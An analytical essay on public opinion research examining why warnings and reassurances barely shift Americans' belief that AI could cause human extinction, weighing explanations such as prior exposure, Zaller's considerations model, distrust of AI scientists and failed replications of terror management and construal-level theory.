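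The table also mixes warnings with reassurance. Nearly all the trials on the threat belief tried to raise it, while the driverless rides, the first chats and the Belgian messages mostly tested whether people would become more comfortable with AI. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the risks article had twice the effect of the benefits article on the same question, though it may just have been better written. If warnings generally change opinions more than reassurance does, comparing a warning about extinction with a reassurance about tax software makes the threat belief look easier to change than it is.

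Two trials each gave people a text to read, then measured both the threat belief and other opinions. The eight pages of warnings changed belief in loss of control more than views on AI replacing experts, and the five headlines changed ratings of catastrophe more than ratings of immediate harm. These results are the opposite of what the claim predicts, but they don't show that the threat belief is easier to change, because both texts were about catastrophe.

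### What a fair comparison would take

To compare the two kinds of opinion, researchers need two sets of messages, one arguing that AI could end humanity and the other arguing, for example, that hiring software treats applicants unfairly. They would randomly assign each participant to read one message or an unrelated text, then ask everyone about both subjects. They would compare how much the first set changes the threat belief with how much the second changes views of hiring software. Asking everyone about both subjects also shows whether a message about one changes opinion on the other, which Schmidt and colleagues tried to find out with their chat.

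The messages on the two subjects should have the same length and format, but they may still differ in strength. Pretesting them for persuasiveness doesn't help much, because a message may score badly only because the opinion is hard to change. It is better to use many messages on each subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that both opinions are equally easy to change, and that the effects of messages on either subject typically differ from their average by 2 points. With one message per subject, the choice of messages alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.8 points between the two effects (2 × √2), however many people took part. With 20 messages per subject, the typical gap would fall to about 0.6 points.

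The questions should also be of the same kind. "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" asks for a prediction, while "Should companies use AI to screen applicants?" asks for approval. A better match for the first question would be "How likely is it that AI screening will wrongly reject most qualified applicants?", answered on the same 0 to 100% scale.

Even when two opinions are measured on the same scale, which one moved more can depend on the unit of comparison. Suppose a message moves the threat belief by 5 points and opinion on hiring software by 3, and that the standard deviation of people's answers is 25 points for the threat belief and 10 for hiring software. The threat belief then moved more in points but less in standard deviations (0.2 against 0.3). A campaigner probably cares about points, while a psychologist who wants to know which opinion people hold more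 firmly may prefer standard deviations. A good study would report both and name its main measure in advance.

None of the experiments described so far meets all of these conditions. The *Science Communication* experiment included no questions about extinction or loss of control, and neither did those of Menon and Zhang or Kleizen and colleagues. The trials that tested texts about catastrophe did not also test an equally strong text about a specific use of AI. Such gaps are common in this field. Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence, the humanlike AI at the center of most warnings about extinction, was "almost absent" from the studies they reviewed, though their search ended in March 2025.

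Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments come closest to a like-for-like comparison of the belief with opinions on specific uses of AI. One could compare the effect of the catastrophe headlines on ratings of catastrophe with the effect of the present-harm headlines on ratings of present harm, with the people, dose and scale all the same. But bias and job losses are harms, not uses of AI, and even the largest experiment could detect only a fairly large difference between the two effects.

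## Explanations from what people already know and trust

A few headlines or a few lines of argument change people's answers about AI and human extinction only slightly. The trials don't show that other opinions about AI are easier to change, so the explanation need not be specific to extinction. One short message may do little because people have heard the warning before, because they already have so many reasons in mind that one more adds little, or because they distrust the source.

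### Hearing the warning again

An experiment measures the full effect of a warning only if the control group hasn't already heard it. Druckman and Leeper (2012) studied this earlier exposure in everyday life, which they call *pretreatment*. Suppose a warning about AI raises the share of people who see AI as a threat from 40% to 50% the first time they hear it, and has no effect after that. If 80% of the public has already heard it, 48% hold the belief before the experiment starts. Reading the warning raises the share to 50%, and the researchers report an effect of 2 points. The other 8 points of change happened before the experiment, so the measured effect can be small even when the belief moves easily.

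This explanation holds only if the earlier effect lasted. In the British chatbot experiments, only about 40% of the effect on political opinions remained after a month. If warnings about AI wear off that quickly, someone who last heard one in March would by autumn be almost like someone who had never heard one. Few Americans went that long without hearing a warning in 2026, though, since most were following the news about a slowdown.

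If pretreatment keeps the effects small, people who have heard a lot about the danger should start out more worried than others and then move less. The Harvard audience fit only the second prediction. Newcomers moved most, and across the whole audience Kestin and Soares found a correlation of −0.38 between how much people had heard and how far they moved. But people who had heard more did not start out significantly more worried, and by the end of the evening they were less worried than the others, with a correlation of −0.25 between earlier exposure and the final estimate.

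If earlier warnings had raised these people's estimates as the talk raised the newcomers', they would have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps they had also heard good objections that canceled out the warnings. Or perhaps newcomers who attend an evening talk on extinction are unusually alarmed to begin with, which would hide the difference. The second explanation seems likelier, but 15 newcomers are too few to settle it.

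A cleaner test would repeat Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 headline experiment with the same headlines. Pretreatment predicts that, after the events of 2026, the control group's rating of catastrophe will have risen and the headlines will add less than a quarter of a point. If the rating has risen but the headlines still add as much as before, another warning could still move people.

### Films as the earlier dose

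Most people saw dangerous machines in films long before they read about them in the news. *Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from robots, notes that the fears people report match typical science fiction plots: robots acting on their own, replacing humans and escaping control. These fears may come from films, but screenwriters may also be borrowing fears that people already had. The same study observes that dangerous robots are more popular in Western stories than in Japanese ones, where good robots may fight evil ones. If films produce the fear, Japanese respondents should be less worried than Americans in polls that ask both the same question.

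Survey evidence on films is mostly correlational. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022) used focus groups and an online survey, and found that Americans' knowledge of AI is patchy. People's beliefs about AI on screen were correlated with their beliefs about real AI. Films may shape beliefs, or people who already fear AI may find the films realistic. Americans who watch more science fiction also tend to support AI more. This is only weak evidence against the idea that films like *The Terminator* cause public fear, because people who like technology probably choose to watch science fiction, and someone can support AI while thinking it might end badly. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but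 that its effect on lay people depends heavily on context.

One experiment comes close to testing the films themselves. In March 2020, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* showed some of its 1,936 American participants a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the AI that runs the Terminators) and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films. The pictures had no effect on their own, which could be because nearly everyone had already seen such images (pretreatment) or because films don't matter. The pictures did interact with the text shown alongside them. Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with a sentence about the end of humanity, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri with a hopeful sentence. That gap overstates the effect, because with 16 combinations of about 120 people each, chance alone would typically put the highest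 about 0.3 above the lowest.

Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that films explain the concern. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, yet hardly any British people picked AI as a likely cause of extinction in YouGov's polls until 2023. Films can't explain a rise that came decades later. They may have shaped how people imagined the disaster, while ChatGPT and the news made it seem possible.

Scholars have tended to blame stories about AI for misleading the public. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The academics thought that the dominant stories treated AI either as a threat or as a cure for everything, and that hype from the media, science fiction and big technology companies misled the public. These interviews are poor evidence of what the public itself thinks. The academics may also be underestimating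 how much experts influence the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements raise awareness of existential risk, and that this awareness may owe more to expert debate than to actual incidents. They made that argument in 2019, and there have been incidents since July 2026.

### One more reason among many

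Pretreatment concerns a message people have already heard. Even a new argument may do little, however, if it has to compete with everything else a person has heard about AI. The political scientist John Zaller built a model of public opinion on this idea. In *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, a chapter of his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, he calls any reason that might lead someone to take one side of an issue a *consideration*. Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, sets out the steps by which people collect considerations and use them:

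1. **Receive.** The more people think about an issue, the more messages about it they meet and understand.
2. **Accept.** People reject messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Poorly informed people generally accept what they receive.
3. **Sample.** When a pollster asks a question, people average the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

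Suppose Dana has two considerations about whether AI could end humanity. She has read that a famous scientist fears it could, and she thinks engineers can always switch AI off. One of the two favors the threat belief, so she is at 50%. She then accepts one new argument for the threat, which gives her two out of three, or 67%. Lee follows the subject closely and has ten considerations, six of which favor the threat belief. The same argument takes him from 60% to seven out of eleven, or 64%. Dana moves 17 points and Lee moves 4, although both understood and accepted the argument.

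In general, if someone has n considerations and a share p of them favor the belief, one more argument for it adds

(1 − p) / (n + 1)

Lee's higher starting point explains little of the difference. If he had started at five out of ten, as Dana did, he would have moved 4.5 points.

The model can also explain why effects fade. Recent considerations come to mind most easily, so a new argument should count for more than older ones on the day people hear it. In the table, it counts three times as much at first (an invented weight) and the same as the others a month later.

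| Person | Before | Same day | A month later | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, one of two considerations | 50% | 80% | 67% | 56% |
| Lee, six of ten considerations | 60% | 69% | 64% | 39% |

Neither has forgotten the argument or changed their mind back. Lee happens to keep about the same share of the effect as the British participants did after a month, but a different weight would have given a different figure. The more useful prediction is that people who knew little should keep a larger share of the effect than people who knew a lot. This is untested, because nobody followed up with the Harvard audience a month later.

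Unlike pretreatment, Zaller's model applies to both warnings and reassurances. A reassuring argument would move Lee from 60% to 55% and Dana from 50% to 33%. If people have heard many warnings and few reassurances, pretreatment predicts that reassurance will still work well on someone like Lee, while Zaller's model predicts that it won't.

Two findings fit the averaging step fairly well. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read both the hopeful and the frightening sentence scored 2.55, between the 2.59 of those who read only the hopeful one and the 2.41 of those who read only the frightening one, though the 2.55 did not differ significantly from either. Catastrophe headlines also left people's concern about present harms intact, which is roughly what would be expected if a new consideration joins the old ones without replacing them.

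The first AI Impacts poll doesn't fit this explanation well. Its respondents read arguments with counterarguments, and three times as many lowered their estimate of disaster as raised it. If two of a person's ten considerations favor the threat, adding one argument on each side should make it three of twelve, raising their estimate from 20% to 25%. The objections came last, so they may have counted for more, but an objection would need more than four times the weight of the argument to bring that person below 20%. A simpler explanation is that people read the objection and rejected the argument. The arithmetic also suits a yes-or-no answer better than a probability, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% doesn't need to have twenty considerations.

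Most people probably have few reasons in mind for or against the idea that AI could cause human extinction. If the belief that AI threatens humanity were harder to change than opinions on hiring software, this model would require people to have more reasons in mind about extinction than about job applications, which most adults have filled in. Researchers could test this by asking participants to list every reason they can think of on each subject and then randomly assigning the messages. Half of the participants should skip the listing, because writing a reason down also brings it to mind.

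Zaller later wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the core of his model "remains sound", but that he had overstated the importance of positions people pick up from leaders. He also thought he had understated opinions that leaders can't easily shape and that citizens may not be able to put into words for a pollster. Unease about AI could well be such an opinion. It was already common in Monmouth's 2015 poll, eight years before the heads of the AI laboratories signed a statement about extinction. A short text might teach people something to say about extinction without changing how uneasy they are.

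### People who have hardly thought about it

Most people have spent very little time thinking about AI and extinction, so one might expect their views to be easy to change, which is a serious objection to any explanation based on what they already know. Research on *attitude strength* makes this objection more precise. The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty, who edited a 1995 book on the subject, describe a strong attitude as one that lasts, withstands challenges, affects how people interpret new information and guides what they do. This definition makes it circular to say that people resist persuasion because their attitude is strong. But people with strong attitudes also tend to consider the subject important, feel sure of their view, know more about the subject and bring their view to mind quickly, and pollsters can measure each of these separately.

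By these measures, most people's belief that AI threatens humanity looks weak. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and few people name it unprompted as a likely cause of extinction. Even among people who had chosen to attend the Harvard talk, only 17% were very or completely confident in their estimate beforehand. All of this evidence predates the alarms of summer 2026, which may have made the subject more important to people.

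The objection is mostly right. Having many considerations may explain why the Harvard experts kept their views, or why forecasters who had argued for eight weeks hardly changed theirs, but these people are a small and unusual group. The newcomers changed their views readily, as expected of people with weak attitudes. Their confidence rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience, so their views may now be harder to change.

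If people hold this belief weakly, headlines probably barely move it because reading five of them is a poor way to receive an argument. A reader learns that some experts fear catastrophe and agrees that it sounds bad, but comes away with hardly any new reasons. The small effects would then be due to the short texts, and would not show how firmly people hold the belief. A researcher could check by asking people how sure they are before showing them anything, then comparing the sure with the unsure. Kestin and Soares asked for confidence before and after, and found that people whose estimates shifted tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), but this does not show whether the least confident people moved most.

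### General views of science and technology

At least until recently, people's views of technology in general predicted their worries about AI better than their politics did. In May 2024, Palm and colleagues asked 1,330 American adults how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes, including AI-generated election lies, robots treating cancer and robots teaching kindergarten. They then estimated how much each of several traits raised or lowered average concern on a scale from 1 to 7.

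| Trait | Difference in concern |
|---|---|
| Agrees fully, rather than not at all, that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | +1.3 |
| Agrees fully, rather than not at all, that Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −1.0 |
| Is a woman | +0.27 |
| Is one step higher on a five-step scale of how often people use tools like ChatGPT | −0.26 |
| Is a Republican or a Democrat | no significant difference |

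The first two rows multiply the published figures by six, the distance from one end of the scale to the other. The resulting figures are large, but both questions are about AI. Someone who fears AI will naturally want scientists to understand the problems first, so the answers may reflect the concern as much as cause it. None of the eight outcomes was extinction, and the closest was that robots might become conscious.

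Personality may matter in a similar way. People at ease with technology viewed AI more favorably in Guingrich and Graziano's 2023 study. Such a trait changes slowly, if at all, so it could keep a person's answers steady for years without making them resist any particular argument.

Politics had little to do with views of AI through 2025. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025) asked American adults to rate scientists on 13 qualities, such as competence and honesty about mistakes. Political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in ratings of AI science in 2025, compared with 17% for science in general that year and 31% for climate science in 2023. Adding people's news sources raised the figure for AI science to 7%.

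In YouGov's polls on extinction, liberals have since become clearly more worried than conservatives. In Zaller's model, people reject a message for political reasons only once they know which side it belongs to. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax," which makes that much clearer to Republicans. So a warning that moved both parties equally in 2024 may now move mostly Democrats. An experiment that reports only the average would show this as a smaller effect.

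### Whether distrust works against every message

Americans trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. In February 2025, participants in the survey by Walter and colleagues rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The ratings of AI science had not changed significantly in a year. If people discount whatever a distrusted source says, a warning that would normally raise belief in the threat by 6 points might raise it by 3, and a reassurance that would normally lower it by 6 might lower it by 3. Distrust would then make the belief look stable in response to both warnings and reassurances.

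Distrust probably doesn't weaken warnings and reassurances equally. AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on the question of unintended consequences. Anyone who thinks AI scientists are careless has a reason to believe that AI could go disastrously wrong, whoever issues the warning. In Zaller's terms, distrust of the people who build AI is a consideration in favor of believing that AI is a threat, and a company that promises its models are safe may remind listeners of that distrust.

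In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) measured two kinds of suspicion, one that governments and corporations use AI to control people and the other that AI itself is working to control humanity. The correlation between them was 0.78 among 300 people, so those who suspected governments and corporations generally suspected AI as well. Zhao and colleagues call both *conspiracy beliefs*, and some of the survey statements go well beyond the belief that AI is a threat, for instance that AI already collects information on purpose to control humanity. People were more suspicious if they thought AI could act without human help or had interests different from ours. Believing that AI is intelligent made no significant difference. So the public's suspicions match the experts' argument about loss of control rather closely, except for the part about superintelligence.

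Brief persuasion also affected these suspicions. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues set in a shop and a bank, describing an AI system as more independent or less aligned with its users' interests increased suspicion. A few sentences can evidently change what people think AI might do, despite their general outlook.

It is still largely unclear whether trust in the speaker changes the effect of a message. The Belgian experiments showed only that trust predicts people's initial attitudes. The closest evidence comes from Orchinik and Rand, who found that a warning about chatbots halved the chatbots' persuasive effect, but they tested this on political issues.

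The missing experiment would have participants read either a warning about extinction or a reassurance, with the same text attributed to either the head of an AI company or a university scientist. If people discount everything a company says, both of its messages will change attitudes less than the scientist's. If distrust of the company is a reason to fear AI, its warning will change attitudes about as much as the scientist's, and its reassurance will have no effect or make people more worried.

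## Explanations from the kind of claim it is

Some explanations depend on what this belief asserts, whereas what people know and whom they trust would affect persuasion on almost any subject. "AI could threaten humanity" states a possibility, and almost anything that happens is compatible with it. Even if AI systems behave well for ten years, they could still threaten humanity in the eleventh.

People can judge a hospital's AI system by counting its mistakes, but years without extinction tell them little about whether AI will eventually cause it. Suppose a radiologist thinks a new system is equally likely to read 95% or 80% of scans correctly. If she checks 20 scans and finds one error, that result is about 6.5 times as likely from the better system, so she should now be 87% sure that she has it. Suppose she also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with each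 of the remaining 74 years equally likely. Ten years without extinction should lower her estimate only to 8.8%.

Other evidence could change her view further, such as the demonstrations of dangerous abilities that the skeptical forecasters of 2023 wanted to see. But most people would hear about such evidence from the news and have to trust whoever reported it.

The word "could" also means that warnings should move people who answer no, but reassurance should hardly move people who answer yes. One plausible story may convince somebody that a disaster is possible, but no amount of good news can show that it is impossible. The trials of short texts fit the prediction about warnings, since the texts changed answers about what AI "could" or "may" do more than they changed stated probabilities. Comparable trials of reassurance are hard to find.

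Argument may still change a belief that daily life can't test. Someone alarmed by an article about hospital AI may calm down after a good experience in a hospital, but nothing in ordinary life would similarly reassure someone alarmed by an article about extinction, so the second article's effect should, if anything, last longer. The lack of a test does explain why ordinary experience might not change the belief that AI threatens humanity. In a study by Schmidt and colleagues, a first chat with a chatbot calmed participants about AI in medicine but not in more abstract areas.

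### General opinions and particular ones

In the 1970s the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that people's attitudes often predicted their behavior badly because researchers were comparing attitudes and behaviors that didn't match. An attitude predicts behavior well when both concern the same action, target, setting and time. A 1979 study of married women by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard became a standard illustration. The women's attitudes toward birth control in general correlated only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years, while their attitudes toward using the pill during those two years correlated 0.57.

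Ajzen and Fishbein also described what an attitude consists of. For each consequence that a person expects, multiply how likely she thinks it is (b) by how good or bad she finds it (e), then add the results:

attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + b₃e₃ + …

Suppose a manager thinks hiring software will probably save time (0.8 × 1) and might reject good applicants (0.3 × −3). Her attitude is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, roughly neutral. An article then convinces her that the software is twice as likely to reject good applicants, and her attitude drops to 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0. Her estimate of the chance of extinction isn't part of this sum, so the article gives her no reason to change it.

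In this scheme, the threat belief is really one of the b's rather than an attitude, so evidence about extinction should change it just as evidence about rejected applicants changes the manager's b. The scheme therefore explains why evidence about one use of AI doesn't change the threat belief, but it gives no reason to expect a good argument about extinction to fail.

People's opinions are less separate than the formula implies. Answers in the *Science Communication* experiment were closely related, which suggests that many people answer different questions about AI from one general feeling.

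### Dread and the unknown

*Perception of risk*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987), summarizes research on why people fear some hazards far more than the number of deaths would suggest. People rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, and two factors accounted for most of the differences. Hazards high in *dread* seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to those exposed. Hazards high in *unknown risk* are new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts' risk ratings followed the expected number of deaths.

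Extinction by AI would presumably score near the top on both qualities, which fits the large majorities who say they are concerned and want the government to keep AI under control. A high score would also suggest that people might react strongly to small accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it badly damaged the industry because people took it as a sign that the technology was not under control. By the same reasoning, the break-ins disclosed in July 2026 should have raised the threat belief considerably. Liberals' rising concern in YouGov's polls fits this, but the flat Reuters/Ipsos result does not.

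Slovic observed that people with strong views about a risk are hard to persuade because they find evidence on their own side more reliable, while people without strong views are easily swayed by how someone presents the problem. Since most people seem to hold the threat belief weakly, his work gives more reason to expect framing effects than resistance.

Good news about AI's usefulness might also indirectly weaken the belief that AI could threaten humanity. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, researchers have repeatedly found that people consider a technology safer if they consider it more useful. People may again be relying on a general feeling. A reassuring message might therefore work better if it described cancers that AI helped to detect than if it argued that extinction is unlikely, although it would still be hard to convince people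 that AI could not threaten humanity.

### Three barriers and eighteen messages

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. Three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and they named three psychological barriers:

- **Avoidance of death.** People put up defenses against reminders that they will die, so they dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".
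- **Misjudged growth.** People underestimate anything that grows exponentially, so fast progress in AI feels unrealistic to them.
- **Lack of personal reference.** People engage with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

To find out what would work instead, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wanted messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

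Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the result when it describes the theme as the weakest "across all demographics".

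Forcing people to choose prevents them from calling every message compelling, but it measures only how persuasive the messages are relative to one another. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so subtracting each message's "least" count from its "most" count gives scores that add up to zero across the 18 messages. Unless all the messages tie, some will score below zero, even if all 18 are excellent. Suppose 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 55% after reading about extinction. The extinction message could still score far lower if most people slightly preferred the jobs message whenever they saw both.

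Each theme also had only three messages, so one poor message could lower its average. A line about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme, which averaged zero without it. The same could have happened to the extinction theme.

Above all, the test did not measure belief. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't ask people, before or after showing them the messages, how likely they thought extinction was, and there was no control group. A woman could pick the extinction message as least compelling because she already agreed with it, because she thought it was nonsense, or because she couldn't see what a petition would do about it. The test didn't measure action either. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the best-scoring theme may not produce many petitions.

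### Reminders of death

The death-avoidance explanation comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that people manage the fear of dying by clinging to their culture and its values. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral. Those who wrote about death then defend their country or worldview more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will also minimize or reject a warning about extinction, but acknowledge they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

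The theory has not done well in recent tests. *Many Labs 4* (2019) reports that 21 laboratories, with 2,220 participants, could not reproduce a classic 1994 finding under any conditions, whether or not the original authors had helped. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported further failures in *Not so terrifying after all*. So did *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online.

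Defenders of the theory can point to a very large older literature. *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, a 2025 review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some of the effects are probably real but many individual results may be spurious. It advises future researchers to follow expert guidance closely and expect a correlation of only about 0.18, or 0.37 standard deviations. If half of the participants in *Many Labs 4* wrote about death, and the effect was similar in every laboratory, the project had 80% power to detect an effect about a third that size. It should therefore have detected an effect of the size the review recommends expecting, unless the effect depends on conditions that the laboratories failed to create.

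One part of the theory did replicate. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had people in 11 countries write about their own death or about dental pain, then form or complete words. One fragment was COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". People who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the task immediately. Terror management researchers had assumed that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then return after a delay. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* calls the contradiction serious. The result also matters for AI, because the avoidance account depends on readers pushing the thought of death away as soon as it appears.

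The AI evidence doesn't seem to show avoidance either. Warnings about catastrophe mostly raised the threat belief. In the message test, focus group participants who discussed children kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, so talk of death did not put them off. Terror management theory concerns a person's own death, though, so this is not a clean test of it. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with moving public opinion. They explain this exception by saying that many viewers remembered the Second World War. If that is right, the film succeeded because viewers could relate to it, and avoidance of death was not much of a barrier.

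### Fast growth and distant risks

Exponential growth misleads people. If a system's ability doubles every six months, it is 1,024 times as great after five years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same fixed gain every six months would predict that it is only 11 times as great. A person who makes this mistake may accept that AI could become dangerous and still think the danger is a century away.

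Misjudging AI's growth is a less convincing explanation for why warnings fail. If people misjudge when AI will become powerful, telling them the date should help. But in Menon and Zhang's experiment on jobs, telling people that machines would replace many workers by 2026 generally worried them no more than telling them 2060. The forecasters of 2023 also disagreed greatly about catastrophe, even though both camps expected very capable AI this century.

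The lack of personal reference is close to what psychologists call *psychological distance*. According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far off in time or space, that happen to people unlike them, or that are unlikely. A year before a wedding, guests may think of it as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. Most people see extinction by AI as unlikely and far in the future, so the theory predicts that they will think of it in vague terms that don't move them.

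Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the theory's basic claim on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers support the theory.

| Kind of distance | Original study | New result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
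| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Other people | none repeated | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | none repeated | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The negative result disappeared once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options, leaving practically no effect of distance, even for likelihood, which matters most for a risk like extinction. A reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the missing effect to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reports a new replication that did find an effect of distance in time. The effect of distance in time is still disputed, but an effect that disappears when ordinary students are a little careless is unlikely to explain national opinion.

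Even if distance doesn't make people think abstractly, a message that brings a risk closer might still persuade them. Research on whether this works for climate change is mixed. van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead to more action. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites an experiment that compared 11 messages among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The message that most increased belief that climate change is a threat worked by making it feel closer. Both findings can be true because the first is about action and the second is about belief.

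The most relevant experiments are about other policy risks that hardly anyone has lived through. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write a story about their own life after a disaster, with an AI suggesting phrases to suit their circumstances. In one experiment, participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, they imagined that a cyberattack had disabled satellites. Control groups read an expert's story on the same subject or wrote about something unrelated.

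| Writing about one's own life, compared with | Effect on how close the risk felt | Effect on policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a story on science funding | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Unrelated writing (science funding experiment) | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading a story on a satellite attack | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Unrelated writing (satellite experiment) | +0.90 | +0.67 |

The two risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but attitudes changed much more on satellites. Some of that difference may come from the questions, because the researchers measured attitudes differently in the satellite experiment, using seven sliders chosen to leave more room for change. In the science funding experiment, attitudes changed only among people who knew little about the subject.

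The satellite result is more informative about the threat belief. Few people have any experience of losing satellites, yet a few minutes of writing moved attitudes by more than half a standard deviation. A good message seems able to overcome a lack of personal experience. Researchers could use the same tool for AI, though a story about losing control would be easier to write than one about human extinction, which no narrator would survive.

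### What people say when they disagree

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey that asked 1,101 Americans, recruited online, for their opinion of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and a few words explaining it. The 342 who disagreed gave these reasons, and some gave more than one.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
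| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

About 80 people, 7% of everyone surveyed, explicitly denied that AI would cause extinction. Half of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, that AI wasn't a threat yet, or both. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Such a person might well agree that AI could destroy humanity one day, and an article that proved this would not address their objection.

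The answers also show that people look for tests in daily life. One person couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably and concluded that the danger wasn't close. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. These are reasonable uses of the evidence they had, although a phone assistant's mistakes are weak evidence of what a laboratory will build in 2035.

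Nobody in these categories gave fear of death as a reason, but people are unlikely to describe their own avoidance that way. Rethink Priorities warns that stated reasons may be rationalizations, so people might still disagree after hearing those reasons answered. The sample also wasn't representative, and the survey dates from 2023. Someone who wondered that year why a dangerous AI couldn't just be shut off might answer differently after the break-ins of 2026. Researchers could easily test whether a short answer to the most common misunderstandings, such as the idea that an AI can only do what someone has programmed it to do, changes people's minds.

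### Rarely thinking about it, and not changing one's mind

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems people have in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues have good evidence that the salience of AI was low in June 2025, when about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Searches for "AI extinction" had also stayed rare. But people can still change their beliefs easily about an issue with low salience. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 10%, read a good argument, move to 20%, and not think about it again until the next survey.

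Each explanation makes different predictions about salience, warnings and reassurance.

| Explanation | Low salience? | Weak effect of warnings? | Weak effect of reassurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is only about what could happen | No prediction | No | Yes |
| Daily life gives no test of it | Yes, since nothing reminds people | No | No |
| People dread it and find it unfamiliar | No, rather the opposite | No | Probably |
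| People avoid thoughts of death | Yes | Yes | No, they should welcome it |
| People misjudge exponential growth | Yes | Only if the warning depends on fast progress | No |
| People can't relate it to their own lives | Yes | Yes, unless the warning is personal | No |

The three barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues propose all predict low salience, which is what the researchers were trying to explain. The barriers explain a stable belief in the threat much less well, because they would lead people to dismiss warnings, welcome reassurance and so worry little. But in Trippenbach and colleagues' own survey evidence, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and most Americans gave similar answers in the polls of autumn 2026.

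By September 2026, most Americans were following the news about a slowdown, yet the Reuters/Ipsos figure had hardly moved. Avoidance or distance can't easily explain this, because people were paying attention. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation. Most people who could be persuaded to say yes to a "could" question had already done so, and nothing that happened that summer gave them a reason to say no.
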